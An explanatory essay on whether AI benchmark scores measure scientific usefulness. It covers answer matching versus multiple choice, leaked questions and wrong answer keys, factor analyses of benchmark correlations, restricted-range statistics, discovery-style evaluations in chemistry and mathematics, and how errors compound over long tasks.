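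In some questions, the correct option looks visibly different from the others. One MMLU-Pro item asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Nine of its ten options carry the unit J/K, and the correct one is 0 with no unit. The total is zero because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. When Google's Gemma 3 27B received the question without the options, it calculated the change for the gas alone and answered 2.89 J/K. In a biology item about what bacterial cells lack, the correct option is much longer than the others.

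As Chandak and colleagues point out, the shortcut scores show that a program can tell right options from wrong ones without seeing the question, but not that models do this when they can read it. Without the special training, the same small model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, well below 41% but more than twice the chance level. A model that works out the answer from the question doesn't need the shortcut, so the 41% can't simply be subtracted from a model's score.

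### How answer matching works

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as an alternative. The model under test receives only the question and writes a reply. A second model, which doesn't have to solve the problem, then checks the reply against the reference answer, as LLM judges already do for many short-answer questions.

To compare grading methods, the researchers needed to know which replies were correct. They started with the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers software can check by rule. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer in free form, and compared each grading method's results with the rule-based results, question by question.

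Raw agreement would be a misleading yardstick. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a grader that marks every reply as correct agrees with the truth 70% of the time. Scott's pi removes the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₑ = ((*p* + *q*)/2)² + (1 − (*p* + *q*)/2)²

Here *P*ₒ is the share of questions on which the two gradings agree, *p* and *q* are the shares that each marks as correct, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The grader that approves everything gets a value below zero.

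Suppose a model writes the correct answer to 50 of 100 problems but picks the correct option on 80, and the two results agree on 66. The average of *p* and *q* is 0.65, so *P*ₑ is 0.545 and π is only 0.25. Chandak and colleagues found a π close to this for multiple choice.

| Grading method on MATH | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Take the option to which the model gives the highest probability as a continuation | 0.07 |
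| Have the model choose among all the options | 0.26 |
| Have the model judge each option separately | 0.43 |
| Have a large model judge the reply without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Have a very small model match the reply to the reference answer | 0.97 |
| Have a large model match the reply to the reference answer | 0.98 |

About 85% of the errors in the standard multiple-choice format were questions the model got right with the options but wrong without them. Judging each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43 because this method often credited the model on the wrong questions.

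The comparison somewhat favours answer matching. A matcher grades the same reply that the rule-based software checked, whereas a multiple-choice test requires a new reply, and a model that solves a problem once may fail on a second attempt. Even two free-form attempts at each question would sometimes disagree, so multiple choice should not be expected to reach a value of 1. But this variation would have to be very large to explain a value of 0.26, and it would not explain why most of the errors are in the same direction.

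### GPQA Diamond without its options

Software cannot check most answers in GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro by rule, so two members of the team graded replies from four models by hand, using search engines and calculators. They graded replies to all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and judged that 126 of those questions made sense without their options and had only one correct answer.

On those questions, even small models that compared replies with a reference answer agreed with the human graders almost as well as the humans agreed with each other. Models that judged replies without a reference answer did worse, and over 80% of the two leading judges' errors came from accepting wrong replies. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points across models without the answer options, and the best model tested in 2025 scored about 60%. Newer models would do better, but scores near 96% on the multiple-choice version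 do not show how much better.

Rankings on GPQA Diamond changed too, with Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 dropping and several small commercial models, including GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moving up. Chandak and colleagues suggest that developers had tuned the commercial models for conversation. In Ran and colleagues' results, rankings also reversed when DeepSeek-V4-flash beat GPT-5.5 with answer options but lost to it without them.

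Evidence from outside science is mixed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put the same news questions to six models in both formats. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70% without options, but the order of the models stayed the same. In *EduArt* (2026), an art history benchmark with seven question formats, no model held a consistent rank. *ClinEdge* (2026) compared seven models on six clinical cases, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed with the format. Ten went from fail to pass when the options were removed and six went from pass to fail, so multiple choice is not always easier. However, the sample is tiny, and one case about the neck accounts for six of the ten changes from fail to pass.

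Answer matching costs no more than multiple choice, because models write longer replies when they have options to work through, but it has limits. Many questions need their options to make clear what kind of answer is wanted, and a question with several good answers needs a reference answer for each. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague replies or several answers at once. They also exclude tasks such as summarising and coding, and suggest evaluating these with rubrics or by running the code.

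### The order of the options

In early work that *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered the answer options. They thought the gaps arose when a model was unsure between its top two or three choices. Other researchers traced part of the effect to the labels, since some models favour a particular letter whichever answer it labels.

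The order of answer options has mattered less as models have improved. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options in questions from the US law-school admission test. Small models' answers changed between right and wrong on 25% to 30% of the questions, and leading models' answers on 0.5% to 6.2%. Gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so average scores hardly moved. A 2026 experiment by Tamba, also summarised in *Bits or permutations?*, could detect position bias only in models with an accuracy between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, there are too few errors to show a pattern. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) still found position bias in leading models on questions about videos.

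Testers can average out position bias by running each question with its options in several orders, but this does not remove choice-only shortcuts, which let a model pick the correct option without seeing the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) withheld the questions of 400 legal items from three models and placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. The models' average scores stayed within 2.2 points of their scores with the original order, so they were recognising the correct option by its content.

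### Leaked questions

If a benchmark's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model's score partly measures memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, for such leaks. The experimenters showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a different test item as leaked only if the model wrote out its complete question, options and correct answer, none of which was in the prompt.

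Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 34.6% of GPQA in this way, or about 155 of its 448 questions, while the other three models reproduced none. ERNIE also had the highest average over 20 benchmarks, at 85.2%. When the experimenters gave no credit for leaked items, its average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four. This adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE might have answered some of those questions correctly without having seen them. The test can also miss leaks, because it doesn't detect a model that has learned an answer but not the exact wording.

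Benchmark questions can leak into training data by accident. *Gaperon* (2025) identifies an educational website that contains a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations. A developer could easily collect such a page when gathering training data from the web. Models that can search the web may also find a benchmark during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that merely name the benchmark, pages that contain the source passage behind a question, and pages that state the answer. The published scores of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Last Exam are for models with tools, so the meaning of those scores depends partly on how well the testers blocked such pages.

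Researchers can also test for memorisation by changing the questions. Ran and colleagues replaced the numbers in their own benchmark's problems, so that a memorised textbook answer would be wrong, and separately reworded the problems. Accuracy barely changed in either case. By contrast, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared 89 familiar programming tasks with modified versions, and two models scored 13.3 and 15.8 points lower on the modified ones. Some of that drop may be because the modified tasks were harder. Leakage varies a great deal between models and benchmarks, so scores cannot all be discounted by the same amount.

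### Wrong answer keys

In 2025 FutureHouse, which also made LAB-Bench, used human reviewers and AI-assisted analysis to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

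Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded in a revision of *Humanity's Last Exam*, explaining that reviewers did not have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes. In their own audit, experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as faulty, which is close to FutureHouse's 29%. Much of the difference between 18% and 29% therefore comes from how many experts have to object. Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they would keep updating.

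The exam kept only questions that leading models had failed. This filter made such errors more likely, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 submissions had wrong keys and models answered 80% of the sound questions correctly, the filter would keep all 50 faulty questions but only 190 of the 950 sound ones. The share of wrong keys would rise from 5% to 21% before any human review.

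In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba later tried to repair the whole exam. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The corrections include questions in which only the written explanation was wrong, so far fewer than 1,143 had wrong keys. Some problems were impossible to solve as written. In one chemistry question, the molecular masses were incorrect, so no combination of the protein and the lipid could add up to the stated total.

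The corrections raised the scores of seven models by about 8 to 12 points (GPT-5.2 went from 33.4% to 43.3%). No model overtook another on the full set, but on the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. The gains may be somewhat overstated because language models helped find the errors and suggest corrections, which could favour answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

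GPQA Diamond has fewer problems. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that experts marked seven of the benchmark's 198 questions as unreliable. If all seven answer keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 96.5%, almost exactly the score of the current leaders. At this level, a higher score could mean that a model had reproduced mistakes in the answer key.

Statistics can help auditors choose which questions to inspect. On a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the test should do better than models that do badly, so a question that breaks this pattern is suspicious. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this idea to select questions, and experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. But a sound question can also break the pattern. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six GPQA Diamond questions,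 probably because strong models agreed on a very plausible distractor while weak models guessed. It takes a specialist to tell such a question from one with a wrong key.

### From accurate scores to usefulness

All of these faults can make a score misstate what a model knows. Guessing and leaks raise scores, while wrong keys usually lower them. A benchmark with unseen questions, checked keys and answer matching would give a much better estimate of how often a model can produce an established answer to a clear question. That estimate may turn out to predict usefulness well, but these experiments can't establish that because none of them measured what scientists achieved with the models.

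In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter calls MMLU buggy, leaked and too easy, and also argues that very few people use language models to answer complex scientific questions. If he is right, better marking would not make the questions more relevant. Answer matching also works only where someone can write down the correct answers in advance, and a chemist asking what experiment to run next cannot do that.

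## Statistical comparisons between scores and other measures of ability

Defenders of benchmarks can argue that a general ability improves models' results on both exams and research tasks, so a score could be a good guide to usefulness even though exam questions look nothing like research. Researchers can partly check this by measuring, across many models, how closely success on one kind of test correlates with success on others.

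### Scores that rise and fall together

For an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) collected results for 4,395 models from a public open-model leaderboard that closed in March 2025. Each model had taken 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, ranging from formal logic to spotting sarcasm. Kearns computed the rank correlation between every pair of tasks, which is 1 if both tasks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average was 0.64. Two tasks that both involve recalling details from a list correlated at 0.93, while a task about sports and a puzzle about liars correlated at only 0.11.

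Kearns also reviews two earlier studies with similar results. Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 across 29 models, and Ilić and Gignac found 0.73 across 591 models.

### The latent factor model

Psychologists met the same pattern in people's test results long ago, and they describe it with a latent factor model. For one language model, the equation is

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of the model's scores on all the benchmarks, and *f* is a shorter list of abilities, or factors, that nobody observes directly. *L* is a table of loadings, which show how strongly each ability is linked to each benchmark. *e* is the part of each score that the abilities do not explain, such as the effect of an odd answer format.

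In a single-factor model, each benchmark score is the general ability multiplied by that benchmark's loading, plus an error. If the scores and the ability are standardised to a variance of 1, and the errors are unrelated to the ability and to each other, the square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variation that the factor explains. The expected correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For example, if a chemistry set has a loading of 0.9 and a law set 0.8, the factor explains 81% of the variation in chemistry scores and 64% in law scores, and the two sets should correlate at 0.72. In practice, researchers estimate the loadings from the observed correlations.

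One factor usually explains most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark's loading on that factor was above 0.76, which implies a correlation of about 0.58 or more between any two benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied principal component analysis, a related technique without the error term, to 19 models and five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. The first component explained 90% of the variation.

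Some skills fit the pattern badly. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the correlation between a coding benchmark and MMLU-Pro was only 0.04, although some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability number that predicts its benchmark scores well, but it also mentions an analysis of nearly the same data in which a second component mattered. The analyst called this component "Claudiness" because Claude models at the time tended to be strong at coding and weaker at vision and mathematics. A laboratory that mostly needs code would want to know a model's score on both components.

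### Predicting an unseen test

Kearns suspects that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size, the number of adjustable values in a model's network. In a standard factor analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and size could account for 47% of the differences in that factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The thesis calls the general factor illusory, which seems too strong when most of the correlation remains. The cause may not matter to a chemist, because if larger models are better at both exams and helping with research, exam scores will still predict how helpful a model is.

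Kearns's alternative makes size an input to the abilities:

*x* = *L*(*w* log *n*) + *e*

In this equation, *n* is the number of adjustable values and *w* sets how fast each ability grows with size. A model's estimated abilities can also be higher or lower than its size suggests. Kearns first transforms the scores to follow an S-shaped curve, which starts at the level of guessing and flattens near 100%. With these changes, the dominant factor split up, and the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

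Kearns held out one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out task to learn how those abilities relate to it, and tested the predictions on the top 20%.

| Predictor | Average error, lowest 80% of scores | Average error, top 20% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns's model | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Principal components of the other scores | 0.91 | 1.47 |
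| Size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |

These are squared errors on the transformed scale, so they are meaningful only when compared with each other. Kearns's model beat the principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and one task accounts for about 70% of that difference. The last row offers more support for benchmarks. Scores on other tasks predicted a new score far better than size did, so they contain information about ability that size does not.

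All three methods were less accurate for the top scores, which are the ones a buyer cares about. The held-out tasks were multiple-choice puzzles from the same collection as the rest, and Kearns acknowledges that they bear little resemblance to real work.

### Rankings that hold when scores do not

Moritz Hardt defends a narrower claim, that a benchmark can rank models correctly even if its scores mean little in absolute terms. In *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

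The evidence comes mostly from image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compared models on the original ImageNet test and on newly collected images. On one version of the new test, the 13 leading models lost 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points of accuracy, but none moved more than one place in the ranking. Other researchers built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images meant to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that they trained six well-known model designs on ImageNot and found gains similar to those on ImageNet. Hardt's essay reports that the designs ranked in the same order on both.

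Hardt does not think this stability extends to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models. One reason is that combined rankings can depend on which other models are included. For example, if model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and the ranking adds up each model's wins against every rival across all tasks, A leads by two wins to one. If two weak models are then added that lose to B on every task and beat A only on the third, B leads by seven wins to six, although neither A nor B has changed. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 questions in four different ways and found that the mix of questions could also reverse the order of two models and change which one a buyer would select.

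The other reason is unequal preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish training on leaked test questions from the legitimate practice of training on material relevant to a test. Developers train on relevant material to different extents, so one model may score higher than another because it is better prepared rather than more able.

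Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove the difference by giving 61 models the same extra training on the practice questions for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau between benchmarks was 0.52 for the models as released, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs. After equal training, the average tau was 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and a single component explained 86% of the variation in scores.

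This is good evidence for a broad ability, at least in models with no more than 14 billion parameters. It is useful to a laboratory that plans to train a model further on its own data, but most scientists use models as released, and for them the lower figure applies. Before the extra training, the agreement between the two science sets was 0.66, no better than their agreement with medical sets (0.67) or general question answering (0.66). A high rank on the science sets was therefore weak evidence of ability in science in particular.

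Equal preparation could also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, a benchmark that tunes every model before the test leads developers to a stable outcome in which the ranking reflects underlying quality. Current benchmarks have no such stable outcome.

### Benchmark scores and people's ratings

Benchmarks may agree with one another only because they all measure skill at passing benchmarks, so it helps to compare them with ratings by people. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025), the largest such study, compared 160 benchmark scores with 55 scores from human evaluations. More than 2,000 paid annotators read over 13,000 conversations and marked on a seven-point scale whether they preferred the answers of a Llama 2 model or of GPT-3.5. Most benchmarks correlated strongly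 with the ratings, which at first seems to give strong support to the defenders of benchmarks. However, ratings for safety and for handling hostile prompts tended to fall as benchmark scores rose, and ratings for open question answering showed no clear relation to most benchmarks.

The study had only four models, so each correlation rests on four points. With so few, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The four were also different sizes of one model, so any two measures that improve with size will correlate across them. Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's ratings from about 150 benchmark scores, using a fit to the other three models. The results were good, but they warn against reading much into them. Most parts of SciBench, a set of university science problems, had little or no correlation with the ratings.

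*RSI Arena* (2026) compared benchmark results with human ratings for ten models, using 795 votes. Progress on the benchmarks as a whole correlated with the human ratings at 0.73, GPQA at 0.77 and SciCode, which tests scientific programming, at 0.82. Two sets of competition mathematics problems correlated at only 0.10 and −0.30. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), scores on exam questions correlated at 0.86 with people's preferences between answers in Estonian.

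The agreement seems to weaken for specialised work. *DR-Arena* (2026) found that two fixed benchmarks for research assistants correlated negatively with people's votes on answers from web-searching models. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, are only weakly related to clinical performance. The paper proposes giving more weight to the questions that best reproduce people's ranking of models.

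That remedy depends on the quality of the preferences. In *RSI Arena*, the longer of two answers won 72% of the decisive votes. A model that reasons at length before giving a short answer can therefore gain on a benchmark while losing votes. The annotators in Schaeffer and colleagues' study judged replies to requests such as how to make minestrone soup. Their preferences are evidence that benchmark scores reflect something people notice, but nobody in these studies measured how much better a scientist worked with a model than without it.

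### Restricted range

Score and usefulness can also correlate strongly across all models but weakly among the models a laboratory would consider. Suppose the correlation across all models is 0.8. The score then accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance in usefulness, and everything else, such as how clearly a model explains its answers, accounts for the other 0.36.

Now take only the leading models, and suppose that their scores have a quarter of the spread (standard deviation) found in the full group. Variance is the square of the spread, so the part linked to the score shrinks to 0.64/16 = 0.04, while the rest stays at 0.36. The score now accounts for 0.04 out of 0.40, or 10%, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.32. In general, if *r* is the correlation over all models and *u* is the leaders' spread in scores divided by everyone's,

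correlation among leaders = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

| Correlation over all models | Leaders' spread is half | Leaders' spread is a quarter | Leaders' spread is a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

If scores and usefulness follow normal distributions, a correlation of 0.8 means that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is the more useful one about 80% of the time. At a correlation of 0.32, this falls to 60%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The score would still pass the trend test, since later models with much higher scores would help more, but it would be a poor way to choose between the leading models in any given month.

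The formula assumes that usefulness rises linearly with the score, that the other influences on usefulness vary as much among the leaders as among all models, and that the score alone determines which models count as leaders. The second assumption is the most doubtful, because leading developers use similar methods and their models may therefore be more alike in other respects too. If the spread of the other influences also shrank to a quarter, the correlation would stay at 0.8.

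The slope can change too. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled ImageNet's pictures more carefully and compared models' accuracy on the old and new labels. Among the weaker half of the models, each extra point of accuracy on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones. Among stronger models the relationship weakened, and some models' predictions matched the new labels better than the original labels did. Flawed answer keys in a science benchmark could have the same effect, and the formula would then overstate the correlation among the strongest models.

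The gap between the leading models' scores varies from month to month. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from the research group Epoch AI, and that two other models were tied at 166. By the November issue, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Testers can also spread scores out by asking harder questions. This helps if the earlier questions were too easy to show real differences between models, but it cannot create differences that matter to a chemist.

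The choice among leading models still matters when their scores correlate only weakly with usefulness. In the worked example, the differences in the leaders' usefulness that are unrelated to score are three times as large as those linked to it (a spread of 0.6 against 0.2). A laboratory would therefore learn more from trying two or three leading models on its own problems than from comparing their scores.

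### Scores and discoveries in mathematics

Mathematics is the defenders' best example of scores and real achievements rising together. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a closed-form benchmark of very hard problems with definite answers that software can check. When the group launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

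Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Anyone who had dismissed the rising scores as mere skill at exams would have greatly underestimated what AI could soon do in mathematics.

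The example is better evidence that rising scores lead to discoveries than that a model's rank predicts which discoveries it will make. An OpenAI model completed the benchmark but an Anthropic model found the proof, so the order of models on FrontierMath did not clearly indicate which would produce the result. An example from one field also cannot show how often rising scores lead to discoveries in others, and mathematics has the unusual advantage that a machine can check the work.

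Automatic checking helps in both training and use. In training, a developer can have a model attempt millions of problems and reward it whenever the software accepts the answer. In use, checking can make even a low success rate useful. If a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof in 500 independent attempts is over 99%, and a proof checker can pick it out without a mathematician having to read them all. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

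### From proofs to laboratory work

Software can also check some scientific work, such as whether a program runs, whether a calculation conserves energy, or whether a predicted structure matches one that experimenters have already measured. In these areas, it is reasonable to expect rising scores to translate into useful results, much as they did in mathematics.

A laboratory experiment is a slower and less certain check than a proof checker. If 1% of a model's suggested catalysts work and each takes a week to make and test, a chemist who tries them one at a time will wait about two years, on average, for the first success. A dirty flask may also make a good catalyst fail. A 1% success rate is ample for a mathematician with a proof checker but could be nearly useless to the chemist, who needs the first few suggestions to be good. Automated laboratories could narrow the gap by making tests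 faster, but they would not help with questions such as whether a problem is worth a year's work.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but expect its effects on society to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by how quickly capabilities improve. In a laboratory, the limit might be the queue for an instrument or the time people need to check a model's suggestions. A model's scores could then rise for a year while the laboratory's output barely changed.

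Models could be much better at tasks that software can check than at open-ended research without the factor analyses revealing it, because the benchmarks in them consist almost entirely of checkable tasks. A strong general factor is therefore evidence about that kind of task. Researchers can only find out whether performance on open-ended research follows the same factor by giving models such work. Epoch AI tried this on a small scale with six models and 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including short research articles. Mantell and Stewart sum up its verdict on whether AI could take over that work as "not yet".

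## Research projects and long tasks scored without users

Several groups have tested models on work that looks more like research, such as planning a synthesis, writing a laboratory protocol or choosing the next experiment. The model's output is scored by software or a second model, or compared with the record of what a laboratory decided, and no scientist works with the model. These evaluations cost far less than studies with users, and they include some of the open-ended work that most comparisons of benchmark scores leave out.

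### Questions drawn from research projects

In December 2025, Song and colleagues released the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, which links questions to the research projects they came from. Panels of experts in four fields chose projects that interested them and broke each one into scenarios, which are recurring pieces of work such as predicting the product of a reaction or choosing how to deliver gene-editing tools into a cell. The panels collected 1,125 questions for 43 scenarios. They generated some from scientific databases, adapted others from existing benchmarks, including GPQA, and wrote the rest by hand. One question describes how temperature, acid and the ratio of ingredients affect a porous material, and asks which of five recipes gives both the highest yield and the largest crystals.

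GPT-5 scored lower on these questions than on GPQA Diamond.

| Question set | Questions | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.86 |
| Materials science | 486 | 0.75 |
| Biology | 200 | 0.69 |
| Chemistry | 276 | 0.60 |
| Physics | 163 | 0.60 |

The averages hide large differences between scenarios. In chemistry, GPT-5 scored 0.85 on planning syntheses but 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum, a standard laboratory measurement.

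Many scenarios, however, are too small for fine comparisons. Each of the ten biology scenarios has 20 questions, so a score of 0.70 has a sampling error of about 0.10. Song and colleagues count GPT-5 as significantly worse than its predecessor o3 in eight scenarios because the gap exceeded 0.075, but in a scenario with 20 questions, a difference of two answers exceeds that threshold.

The leading models also had similar strengths and weaknesses. In chemistry and physics, the scenario scores of every pair among the top four models correlated at more than 0.8, so a laboratory that switches from one of these models to another is likely to find many of the same weaknesses.

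### A loop of proposals and tests

The evaluation also includes eight projects in which a model has to find something: a route for making a molecule, a drug-like molecule, a metal complex, a stable crystal, a protein sequence, a set of genes to alter, an equation that fits some data, or the lowest-energy arrangement of interacting magnetic spins. Each project runs as a loop:

1. The model receives a goal and usually some starting candidates.
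2. It proposes new candidates, often by changing one of the old ones or combining two.
3. Software checks the proposals and calculates how good they are.
4. The results go into the next prompt, and the loop repeats until the model succeeds, stops improving or uses up its budget.

The software plays the part of the experiment, so no model had to cope with a contaminated sample or a faulty instrument.

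Song and colleagues tested four models on all eight projects: GPT-5, GPT-5-chat (a version without extended reasoning), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. No model did best on every project. Question scores and project results often agreed. The models did well on algebra questions and found better equations than PySR, a widely used program for finding equations. They did poorly on questions about quantum information and condensed matter physics, and in the project on magnetic spins only DeepSeek-R1 beat a simple evolutionary algorithm. In two projects the scores and results disagreed, with the models doing better than their scores suggested in one and worse in the other.

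### Good answers with poor routes, and the reverse

Retrosynthesis means working backwards from a target molecule to starting materials that a chemist can buy. One of the 48 questions shows a molecule and four single-step ways to take it apart, and the model must identify the poor choice. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on questions like this. In the project, models had to plan complete routes to 100 difficult targets, with up to 100 queries for each. A route counted only if every molecule was chemically valid, every reaction matched a database derived from patents, and every starting material was for sale.

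| Method | Targets solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 |
| GPT-5-chat | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42 |
| Six conventional search methods | 26 to 83 |

Many of the failures were bookkeeping errors. In 28% of its steps, GPT-5 tried to take apart a molecule that was not on its current list, and it often wrote a molecule's formula in an invalid form. Song and colleagues point out that the models can write valid formulas in general but lose this ability when writing out a long route. The multiple-choice questions test chemical judgement but don't require a model to keep a list of molecules up to date.

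The reverse happened with metal complexes, in which a metal atom holds several smaller molecules called ligands. No model did well on the questions about them. In the project, models chose ligands from a set of 50 to attach to a palladium atom. They had to find the complex with the highest polarisability (how easily an electric field distorts its electron cloud) among 1.37 million possibilities. They began with 20 random examples and proposed ten more at a time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 each found the best complex within 100 proposals in all five of their runs. A hundred random picks would include it about 0.007% of the time.

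Song and colleagues conclude that discovery does not strictly require exact knowledge of how structure determines properties, and that a sense of which direction leads to improvement may matter more. Another, simpler explanation is that the evaluation has only 18 questions on metal complexes, and they concern other properties, such as oxidation state and redox potential. Polarisability tends to rise with a molecule's size and number of electrons. A model that infers this from the first 20 examples can keep choosing similar ligands without being able to answer any of the 18 questions.

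### How far this counts against question scores

Song and colleagues call conventional benchmarks insufficient proxies for scientific discovery. The fall in scores from 0.86 to between 0.60 and 0.75 is weak support for that conclusion, because the new questions are also closed-form and so may be no better a guide to research.

Models can also score lower on a harder test and still keep the same ranking. New test images, for example, lowered the accuracy of the leading image classifiers but barely changed their order. Some familiar rankings hold on the new questions too. Larger versions of GPT-5 beat smaller ones in all four fields, and DeepSeek's reasoning model generally beat the version without reasoning.

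The projects provide more relevant evidence, but 85% of questions and 53% of targets are not on a common scale. A test of whether question scores rank models correctly would have to check whether models with better retrosynthesis answers also solve more targets. GPT-4o's lead over its two successors hints that they may not. But each model had only one run, and with 100 targets, chance could easily produce a gap of seven. With only four models, the two rankings would also be identical one time in 24 even if question scores and project results were unrelated.

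The two mismatches do count against the claim that a laboratory can use a score to predict how much a model will achieve. A chemist who relied on the 0.85 would have expected too much of GPT-5, and one who relied on the answers about metal complexes would have missed a very efficient search tool.

### Why errors compound, and when they do not

The projects also differ in how they treat mistakes. A synthesis route is a chain, in which one impossible reaction spoils the whole plan. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

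chance that all *n* steps succeed = *pⁿ*

Ten steps at 90% each succeed together only 35% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 96% | 66% | 13% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Saturated benchmarks can hide differences between models that matter a great deal in long projects. Scores of 96% and 98% look almost the same, but if those were the rates at which two models completed each step of a 50-step task, the better model would finish the task nearly three times as often.

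The sum assumes that nobody notices an error and that errors are independent. Suppose a check catches a fraction *c* of failed steps and the model gets one more try. Each step then succeeds with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*)*cp*

With *p* at 90% and *c* at 80%, each step succeeds 97.2% of the time, and ten steps in a row succeed 75% of the time instead of 35%. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps also gives the wrong answer when errors cluster. A model that completes every step in nine projects out of ten and fails repeatedly in the tenth has a project success rate near 90%, however long the projects are.

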